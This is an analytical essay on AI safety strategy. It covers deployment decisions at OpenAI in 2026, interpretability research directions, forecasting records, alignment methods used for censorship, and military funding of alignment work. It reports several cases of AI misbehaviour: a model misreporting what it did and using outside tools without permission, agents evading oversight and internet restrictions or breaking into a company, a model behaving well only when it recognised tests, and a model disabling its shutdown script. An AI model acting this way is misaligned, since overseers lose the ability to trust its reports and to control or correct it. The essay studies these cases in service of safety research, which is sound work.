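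His forecast about preference learning has held up well, since companies eagerly adopted the method once ChatGPT appeared. But this weakens his criticism of the people who work on it. If industry was always going to develop the method, safety researchers who did so brought deployment forward only a little. The ranking also understates the direct effect of alignment research, which is that more deployed systems will do what people ask. And if safe systems are cheap and useful, a company has less to gain by deploying an unsafe one.

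### Whether leaders wait

Dai's argument assumes that leaders will not deploy an AI system until the safety problems they can see are solved. One of his readers called this the *halt assumption* and doubted it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Others pointed out that software companies have long released products with known faults and fixed the faults later, and that competition might push leaders to deploy even a system with a 20% chance of catastrophe.

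Dai answered that his argument still holds if one replaces "legible problems" with the problems that would hold up deployment. This is logically correct, but the argument then applies to fewer problems, and it is less clear which ones. Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on the document that describes how its models should behave. One reader thought it very unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because that document was mediocre. If so, without Carlsmith, Anthropic would have released the model on the same date with a worse document.

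The recommendation to make hidden problems visible depends even more than the criticism does on the assumption that leaders will halt deployment over problems they can see. If they deploy anyway, showing them another problem may attract more researchers to it but won't delay deployment. Dai himself doubts that anyone can explain all the problems on his list to the people who matter, and suggests that it might be more effective to convince them that important problems they can't see probably exist. A leader who believed that would have a reason to wait even after engineers had dealt with every known problem.

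### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 provide the best evidence so far on whether leaders wait. In August the company paused part of its work on a model called Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, but said it would eventually release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of such concerns. OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs suspended until it could move them to more secure systems, and it prioritized moving its safety and alignment work.

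OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company had strengthened its protections against harmful use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the model to businesses at first so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems.

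This is close to what Dai describes. An obvious danger slowed the work, safety staff reduced the danger, and the release went ahead within weeks. Without the new protections, OpenAI might have waited longer, which would support Dai's argument, or it might have released the model with weaker protections, in which case the safety staff did only good. Nobody outside the company can tell which it would have done.

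On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but in alignment tests it was less honest than the previous version about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

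Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up too easily, which the company calls laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within its instructions. A researcher who found a way to achieve both would be doing alignment research and also removing the obstacle to a release, as the developers of RLHF did.

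OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that the halt assumption is sometimes true. It gave up a stronger product a day before its annual developer conference, where it competes with Anthropic for customers. But the decision also fits a weaker rule, that a company won't release a model that behaves worse than the one it already sells. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market even though OpenAI had warned that it can at times evade human oversight, according to The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. Under the halt assumption, OpenAI should have held Astra back until that fault looked solved.

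OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. According to Mint, the company turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable than the one it had cancelled. The case is weak evidence of what a company would do if it had nothing else to sell, or if waiting meant falling a year behind a rival.

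A model's release date may also be the wrong deadline for safety research. One of Dai's readers pointed out that a disaster could begin while a company is still training or testing a model, and many of the known incidents in 2026 involved models that OpenAI had never planned to release. That summer, hundreds of its internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. If the danger starts inside the company, researchers have only until the system is built to work on hidden problems, and delaying its release gives them no more time. In September, OpenAI did pause training on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Pausing training does give researchers more time before the next system exists, but no more than the length of the pause.

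## Interpretability: whether good researchers are good judges of strategy

Christiano and Habryka both know a lot about language models, but their estimates of how much RLHF sped up the arrival of powerful AI depend mostly on how investors and rival companies reacted to ChatGPT. Technical skill may not help much with questions like that.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a good field for examining whether good researchers are also good judges of strategy. In late 2025, a leading interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed its research direction, partly for strategic reasons. Earlier that year, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, had argued that success in research is weak evidence of good strategic judgment.

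### What interpretability was for

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called *activations*, which record how strongly the network's units, or *neurons*, respond. Anyone who runs the model can see the activations, but they aren't labeled. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out what they mean and how the network computes each set from the one before. According to Amodei, the conventional wisdom for decades was that this was impossible, and Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt it systematically.

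Researchers hoped that interpretability would make AI safer in several ways. Olah put auditing first, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Auditors would look inside a model before its release and catch problems in time to fix them. Interpretability could also help explain failures afterwards. If a model puts a security flaw into important code, its developers need to know whether it was pursuing a hidden aim or had misread its instructions. While a model is in use, a program could monitor its activations for signs of misuse. People who know why a safety method works can also better predict whether it will work on the next model.

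The early obstacle was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that fired at both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the first network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary of concepts. They scored it on how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how few entries it needed.

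Early successes in 2023 drew tens of millions of dollars into the field. But Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different dictionaries from the same model. An entry that seemed to mean "God" might also fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

### What the DeepMind team stopped and started

Nanda's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal and cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. It now chooses problems it expects to matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It measures progress on *proxy tasks*, tests on today's models that stand in for problems with future ones. It tries the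 simplest methods first and gives open-ended exploration about two weeks to show promise.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behavior, because the model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them. The team thinks it unlikely, but worth checking, that subtracting the pattern itself caused some of the bad behavior.

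The team can sometimes explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model had been given conflicting instructions. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

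Some of the reasons for the change were technical. The team had predicted that classifiers built on an autoencoder's dictionary would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing selected knowledge from a model, and they always left part of the activations unexplained. In addition, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often make up for it, which makes the experiment's results harder to interpret.

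The other reasons were strategic. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gave special weight to the possibility that AGI was two to five years away. It expected the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. It also thought too many people in interpretability were following their curiosity, so an extra researcher would do more good on a practical problem. It admitted that it was hard to tell whether reverse engineering in particular was overcrowded.

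The technical results could not have settled the matter, because the team accepts that complete reverse engineering might still succeed with more time and money. Suppose that complete understanding would be worth five times as much as practical work, but would take eight years and have only a 50% chance of success, while practical work is certain to succeed in time. Complete understanding is then the better choice only if the chance of having eight years left is above 40%, since 0.5 × 5 × 0.4 = 1. Experiments on autoencoders can change the estimate of success, but they provide very little evidence about whether eight years are left, which depends on investment, chip supplies and government policy as well as on research.

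### Objections from people who kept the older aim

A member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defense of trying to understand networks completely. A programmer can look for a bug by printing messages at various points in a program, but a debugger that shows the program's whole state often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Complete understanding would similarly expose wrong assumptions about a model suspected of scheming. It would also be more likely to carry over to AGI, which may look very different from current models, while a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

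The reply also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give good feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the improvement, because OpenAI trained its models specifically to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers had to work with an existing one. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures yet devised.

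Christopher Potts of Stanford argues more generally in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He adds that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. One reader of the OpenAI reply doubted that a person could ever keep all of a large model's detail in mind, since the model has absorbed so much of the world's detail, but still wanted some of the field to keep trying.

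In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the team's way of choosing projects steers people away from important science, because it asks which work will have the most impact or will pay off within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which people can plan.

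Wei Dai pointed out that curiosity had driven most of AI's progress and so helped create the danger that safety researchers now face. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, but the field had put that goal aside to chase measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit a theory afterwards.

Ngo's examples also leave out the curious people whose work led nowhere, and nobody knows how many there were for each Newton. His objection is itself partly strategic, because he recommends curiosity for its long-run results. It works better against the habit of demanding that researchers explain in advance how each project will help. The DeepMind team partly agrees with him and wants some of the field to follow curiosity, though its members disagree about how much.

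### What both sides have produced since

The clearest practical result is a cheap way to catch people who ask an AI model for help with cyberattacks. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, which the model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probes did badly on long prompts. Averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal from a few suspicious lines among thousands of harmless ones, so they designed probes that use the highest score instead. The best probes were about as accurate as having a full language model judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the doubtful 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. They do little to stop attackers who keep rewording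 their requests until one gets through.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favors descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts using the method, and in less than 3% using other tools.

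However, the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it, so the method provides neither real understanding nor dependable monitoring. That is too harsh, given the fourfold improvement, but auditors still miss the motive 85% of the time, so they can't certify that a model is safe.

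On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata, who studies the internal parts of neural networks at the AI company Goodfire, argued that his field had misread its best-known evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons in early image models that seemed to respond to unrelated things. He now thinks one of these, which responds to both cats and cars, detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata had seen the relevant grid of pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing it might show.

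In 2023 Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer tools, he estimates about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he puts the figure near 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. thezvi warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures measure different things.

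Later studies support part of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and that people can describe them concisely. But the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), who tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found a difficulty with scale. The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons for each word or word fragment than the smallest does (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons in all, so a person tracing one prediction has far more to read.

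Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. He also worried that a neuron whose main function is harmless could contribute to something harmful when it fires with others. This is a good reason not to treat a list of neuron meanings as proof of safety.

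Still, the new results count somewhat against the judgment that complete understanding was far out of reach. They don't show that Nanda's team chose badly, because Goodfire made its progress without the team's help and Google got its probes. If everyone in interpretability had followed the team's advice in 2025, the field would probably have gotten these results later.

### Nanda's argument about strategic skill

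After talks on interpretability, people often ask Nanda whether the field will help with alignment, or whether any of it matters if some labs ignore safety. He thinks they take his answers too seriously. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda argues that research and strategy take fairly different skills, and that people defer to successful researchers without checking whether they are also good at strategy.

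Part of his argument is about feedback, and resembles Oppenheimer's point that experiments expose mistakes in physics but not in politics. Someone with a mistaken idea about how governments will respond to AGI may never see evidence strong enough to change their mind. Some people who do excellent work when they get frequent feedback do much worse without it.

Strategic questions also require some idea of whether the United States will start a government program to build AGI, how much companies will pay for extra safety, which lab can afford to build AGI first, and whether the main danger is misuse, accident or loss of control. Interpretability researchers aren't hired for knowing such things, and Nanda includes himself in this. Groundbreaking research is better evidence of judgment, especially if someone has done it more than once. But it mostly shows that a person can pursue an ambitious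 goal, and is weaker evidence that they can pick the goal that will matter.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 20% of people in a field have good strategic judgment, and that half of these are excellent researchers, compared with a quarter of everyone else. Among every 100 people, 10 excellent researchers would have good judgment and 20 would not. Learning that someone is an excellent researcher would therefore raise the chance that their strategic judgment is good from 20% to 33%. This is useful but weak evidence, because two-thirds of excellent researchers would still lack good strategic judgment.

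The history of interpretability makes the contrast between research and strategy less sharp than Nanda suggests. His own team said that for six months it had learned little about whether autoencoders were the right approach, although it could measure every improvement in their scores. Researchers also misread the cat-and-car neuron for years, even though they had the pictures. Experiments correct mistakes quickly within a research program, but researchers get slow feedback on their choice of program, as they do on strategy. Those who have experienced such a mistake may have learned something useful about both choosing a program and strategy.

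Nanda still thinks researchers should spend a fair amount of time improving their strategic judgment, particularly if they lead research, and he tries to do so himself. His argument is a reason for both researchers and other people to distrust a researcher's confident views on strategy, but it doesn't justify a team leader picking projects without asking what they are for.

Readers can apply the same test to the DeepMind post. The team's evidence on autoencoders deserves a good deal of trust because the team ran the experiments, but its view that AGI may be two to five years away deserves less. The post lists the premises its advice depends on, so a reader who expects AGI in thirty years can see which parts to discount.

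### What forecasting records show

Forecasting tournaments give strategic thinkers some of the feedback they usually lack. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one that brought together experts on AI and other risks with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. According to its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

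Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also asked how well AI would perform on several tests by 2025. The institute scored these forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
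| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped. This is limited evidence, because all four results have the same cause, faster progress than expected. The questions also covered only the abilities of future AI, the item on Nanda's list that researchers are most likely to know about, and not how companies or governments would respond. Researchers have better grounds for trusting their forecasts of what a method will do than their forecasts of who will regulate it.

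Specialists who study these questions full-time also change their minds a great deal. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

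Forecasters should revise their views when the evidence changes, so the revision doesn't count against the group. But it does affect anyone who relied on the old dates. A student who had just begun a three-year project because of those dates would now learn that the same specialists think the decisive change will probably come before the project ends. The authors also still disagree, with estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranging from 35% to 65%.

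### Acting on uncertain judgment

A researcher who accepts all this can save time choosing a project by deferring to a specialist, which makes sense if the specialist has a record that others can check. Forecasters who publish dates for their predictions build such a record as those dates pass. Fame as a researcher is a poor substitute, for the reasons Nanda gives. If everyone defers to the same few people, their mistakes also spread through the whole field.

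Nanda recommends learning many people's views well enough to argue for each of them, and then forming a combined picture. He thinks developing one's own view is valuable but somewhat overrated. Averaging helps because different people's errors partly cancel out. If ten people's estimates of a probability are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about 6 points (20 / √10). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by about 15 points, and adding more people hardly helps. Nanda warns that people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most, so averaging the views of ten colleagues at one lab reduces error much less than averaging those of ten people from different places.

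Researchers shouldn't all follow the field's average judgment, even when that judgment is good. Suppose a field of 100 researchers gives path A a 60% chance of being right and path B a 40% chance. If everyone acts on the field's best guess, all 100 will work on A. But the first few people on a path usually achieve more than the last few. If the value of a successful path grows with the square root of the number of people on it, the best division is about 69 people on A and 31 on B, which has an expected value about 20% higher than putting everyone on A. When 80 people are already working on A, the next one should join B, even if they agree that A is more likely to be right.

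Researchers who disagree about strategy can therefore agree about what the field should do. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and hoped that both would keep publishing. The DeepMind team likewise said its advice was about what the next researcher should do, and called reverse engineering one bet among several. To give this kind of advice, a researcher has to know how many people are working on each approach, which is much easier to find out than when AGI will arrive.

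Some work is useful in most of the futures a researcher can imagine. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends settings that look promising from several perspectives, such as deception in models that companies have already released. A probe that catches requests for cyberattacks is useful whether AGI is two years away or twenty. The drawback, as with RLHF, is that companies would often do such work anyway.

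All these methods require some attention to strategy. Researchers who give it none tend to drift toward problems they find interesting or know how to solve. The DeepMind team says that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are drawn to elaborate techniques and can spend many months on a puzzle that turns out not to matter. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the team's own approach leads to a similar drift. If interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a test score, the work that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

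Both complaints are plausible, since a researcher may continue because a puzzle is beautiful or a score is rising, regardless of whether the work will help. The team's remedy is to set a date in advance for deciding whether to continue, and to discuss the decision with someone outside the project.

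## Alignment research in the hands of governments: censorship and military funding

Alignment methods don't guarantee that a model's designers have good aims. Google's probes detect when people ask Gemini for help with a cyberattack. The same kind of probe, trained on different examples, would detect when people ask a chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A Chinese regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare thousands of questions that their chatbots must refuse to answer. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to let it use a model for every lawful purpose.

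### Three places to censor a model

In *Position*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment methods are dual use, and that governments and companies already use them to make models withhold information (censorship) or slant it (manipulation). All alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so the paper defines misuse as alignment that violates internationally recognized human rights, such as freedom of expression, or that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge what those people decided.

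A developer can shape a model by filtering the text it learns from, by training it on preferences, or by controlling it while it runs. A censor can use the same three methods, each of which requires different resources. The *weights* in the table are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Method | Access needed | Computing power | Expertise | Ease of change | Depth of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
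| Filtering training data | Original training process | Very high | High | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Training on preferences | Model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
| Controls at run time | Running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

Developers routinely filter training data to remove duplicates, personal details and pornography. A censor can use a list of keywords to remove a historical event, or a trained classifier to remove a whole point of view. The model then can't reproduce the removed material unless someone supplies it later. But changing the data requires retraining the model from scratch, which few organizations can afford. Chinese companies filter out text that conflicts with "core socialist values", and the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has built a collection of approved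 text for training models.

Filtering can also affect models that the censor doesn't control, even if the companies that make them don't intend it. Studies cited by Ball and Hackemann found that Western models withhold some information when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because censorship has shaped much of the available Simplified Chinese text.

Training on preferences, which includes RLHF, is cheaper. A censor can choose loyal raters or, if an AI model does the judging, rewrite the principles it uses. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

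Controls applied while a model is running are the easiest to use. A company can give its chatbot hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*, or have a classifier block answers before users see them. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted, apparently because xAI had edited the system prompt. Grok began promoting claims of a white genocide in South Africa. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler, so even the person in charge of a model may not get the slant they wanted.

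Ball and Hackemann's US government example is the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. This is much weaker evidence of censorship than the Chinese rules. The administration's supporters could reply that the original instructions slanted the models, and the paper's test for misuse doesn't clearly settle who is right. Musk's changes to Grok fit the test better, because one owner made them for his own purposes and users had no say.

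### How much better methods help a censor

One objection is that a government can censor AI without help from alignment researchers, by banning foreign models, as China has done, or by blocking words. Ball and Hackemann accept this but point out that a more accurate classifier also makes censorship more effective.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million questions a day, 10,000 of them about forbidden subjects. A crude keyword filter blocks 90% of the forbidden questions, but also 2% of the harmless ones. It stops 9,000 forbidden questions and about 200,000 harmless ones, which will annoy many users. A better classifier blocks 99% of the forbidden questions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it stops 9,900 forbidden questions and only about 10,000 harmless ones. The government gets slightly more censorship, and the company gets a product that people will use. The better classifier mostly removes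 the conflict between their interests.

Better methods can also make control harder to notice. Users know something is missing when a chatbot refuses to answer, but a model trained to give a fluent, slightly slanted account of the same event gives them no reason to look elsewhere. This matters more as more people rely on chatbots for information. In a six-country survey cited in the paper, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

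People can currently undo much of what preference training does by training the model further or writing *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its restrictions. Safety researchers try to prevent both, because terrorists could use them to get help with weapons. But a method that made a model's refusals impossible to remove would also work for political refusals. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view on which jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Someone who holds this view might want alignment research to stop altogether.

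Ball and Hackemann reject that conclusion. They cite reports of people driven to suicide after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and the danger that criminals will use models without safeguards. They also expect the harm from misaligned systems to grow as AI acts with less supervision. Another reason not to stop is that the researchers most likely to give up would be those who worry about censorship, while the engineers who prepare refusals for the Chinese regulator would carry on with their existing methods.

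Another objection is that the law prevents such misuse in liberal democracies. The European Union requires AI companies to disclose some of their training methods and data to the authorities. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, though it may also protect a company that slants its model voluntarily. These laws don't protect people in a country where the government is the censor. They may not protect people elsewhere either, because a company that wants to sell in a strict country may apply that country's rules to all its users to avoid the cost of a separate version.

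### What a researcher would do differently

Ball and Hackemann want alignment researchers to spend more effort on detecting misuse. Existing tests for censorship mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese politics or historical figures, and tests for political bias often use a single country's idea of left and right. Ball and Hackemann call for tests that cover many countries, also measure authoritarian leanings, and work without AI companies' cooperation. They also want these companies to show independent auditors the rules and data they use for alignment.

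They also ask researchers to be more honest about their own papers. Many AI conferences require a statement about a paper's effects on society, but an analysis of the statements submitted to NeurIPS in 2020 found that most were superficial and focused on benefits. Under ICML's guidelines, a single stock sentence is enough in many cases. A more honest statement would be specific, for example that a new classifier would work equally well for blocking political questions.

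Finally, the paper recommends competition between models, so that people who discover censorship can switch, and public education, so that they know to look for it. These remedies work best where they are least needed, since a German user who learns that a chatbot hides something can try another, but a Chinese user can't legally choose most of the alternatives. A censor could also use a public test for censorship to check that a model hides everything the censor wants hidden. This is a small drawback, given how many test questions the Chinese regulator already requires.

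The paper does not tell researchers to choose their methods differently, though its analysis supports doing so. Suppose a researcher could either make refusals harder to remove or build a tool that reveals what a model has learned to hide. Making refusals harder to remove helps whoever controls the model, good or bad, while the tool mostly helps people who don't control it and would be useful against a company's hidden slant as well as a government's. Anthropic's tests of natural language autoencoders, which sometimes uncovered a hidden motive, are early work on such tools. Protecting refusals may still be the better choice for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a researcher has to compare the likely users of each project before deciding.

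### AICRAFT and the argument over military money

Alignment researchers who wouldn't help a foreign censor may still be asked to work for their own country's armed forces. In early 2026 AE Studio, a technology company, invited them to apply to AICRAFT, a pilot program with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The premise was that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. AE Studio would choose six researchers and lend each a team of engineers for two weeks. The researcher would contribute about two hours a week and receive $1,000, and the engineers would work at least 60 hours. The most promising project might continue for three months.

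AE Studio wanted risky ideas that a researcher's employer or usual funders wouldn't support, and it was open to any approach. Six short projects can't change the field much by themselves, but AE Studio hoped they would persuade the government to spend far more on alignment than charities can. Applicants were therefore also helping to decide whether the armed forces should become a major funder of alignment research.

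AE Studio argued that the armed forces need alignment more than most customers do. They can't deploy a system that might pursue hidden aims or behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, so they have a motive to solve the problem, and they also have the money.

One reader, strongly opposed to war, replied that armed forces are the organizations most likely to misuse AI and to want dangerous AI. This reader compared the invitation to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference, and objected to American military action in Iran and Venezuela. The reader thought that aligning AI with an army's wishes wasn't enough, and that AI systems should have firm moral principles of their own, such as respect for peace and the law.

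A defender of the program answered that the money came from the basic science budget and would not pay for weapons. The defender argued that if alignment researchers refused it, the Pentagon would build AI systems anyway, with fewer and worse safeguards, so refusing would keep the researchers uninvolved but make the outcome worse. The defender cared only about whether the research lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and dismissed the call for moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

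The defender is right that refusing also has consequences, but the case for AICRAFT relies on two claims that support different conclusions. If the Pentagon will use its AI systems whether or not they are reliable, alignment research makes those systems safer. If it won't use them until they are reliable, as AE Studio argued, alignment research allows it to start using them. Dai's readers disagreed in the same way about whether AI companies wait for safety problems to be solved. Both claims may be partly true, since an army could develop a weapon regardless and still hold it back until it worked well enough. The research would then make weapons both safer and more common.

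Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous drones, and 1% of them attack the wrong target in a year, making 10 mistakes. Alignment researchers then reduce the rate to 0.2%. If the army keeps the same number of drones, there will be 2 mistakes a year, but if it expands its fleet to 10,000 because the drones have become dependable, there will be 20. The research reduces mistakes only if the number of drones grows less than fivefold. Even if mistakes increase, the research could save lives overall if the new drones replaced bombs that killed more bystanders.

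A researcher who cares about consequences should also count the many harms that fall short of catastrophe. For example, a government could use a perfectly reliable weapon to fight an unjust war.

The point about basic science is stronger than it may seem, because if a researcher would publish the same result with civilian money, the armed forces could read it either way, and refusing their money would change little. The terms of the grant then matter more than its source. Another reader asked who would own the results of an AICRAFT project, whether its code and data would be released, and what a researcher would have to do before publishing. If the Pentagon could keep the results to itself, military funding would give it an advantage that civilian funding would not.

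### The case for defense work, and a warning

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which announces a joint program with the National Science Foundation, makes a broader argument for defense research. It says that companies neglect many AI problems that matter for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. If so, a university researcher who works on them adds something that industry wouldn't have produced, which is hard to say of much commercial alignment research. A report on the program from DARPA (2026) adds that it would give universities computing power and models on the scale that frontier labs use. Few academics could get either on their own.

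There are also moral reasons to do defense work. A democracy may need advanced weapons to deter a country that is building them without restraint, and the people working on those weapons should include some who worry about accidents. Researchers who believe that elected governments should control powerful AI also have a reason to help their government understand it. Rotblat joined the British bomb project to deter Germany, and leaving after Germany had given up its own project doesn't show that he was wrong to join.

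Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons may make wars more frequent, even if the weapons work perfectly and each war kills fewer civilians. Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die, and autonomous weapons put fewer of those soldiers at risk. Better alignment would not remove the danger of more frequent wars and could increase it by making the weapons more useful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that a country might have to build fully autonomous weapons if an aggressive rival developed ones that nothing else could stop, but they think this situation is far from certain to arise.

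Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that autonomous weapons could harm AI research. Once armies depend on these weapons, machine learning becomes a critical defense technology, and governments will want to control it. They may restrict what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with, as they did with nuclear scientists. The paper points to American visa bans on some Chinese researchers as an early sign. It also cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who became the father of China's rocket program after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

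They expect these restrictions to fail as well as do harm, because the necessary software is already public and the weapons don't need the best chips. One advanced drone, the V-Bat, runs on a chip that performs about 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls in 2023 began at 4,800 trillion. This argument is convincing for drones but less so for the large language models that armed forces have since begun using to analyze intelligence, because those need many advanced chips and only a few companies can build the best models.

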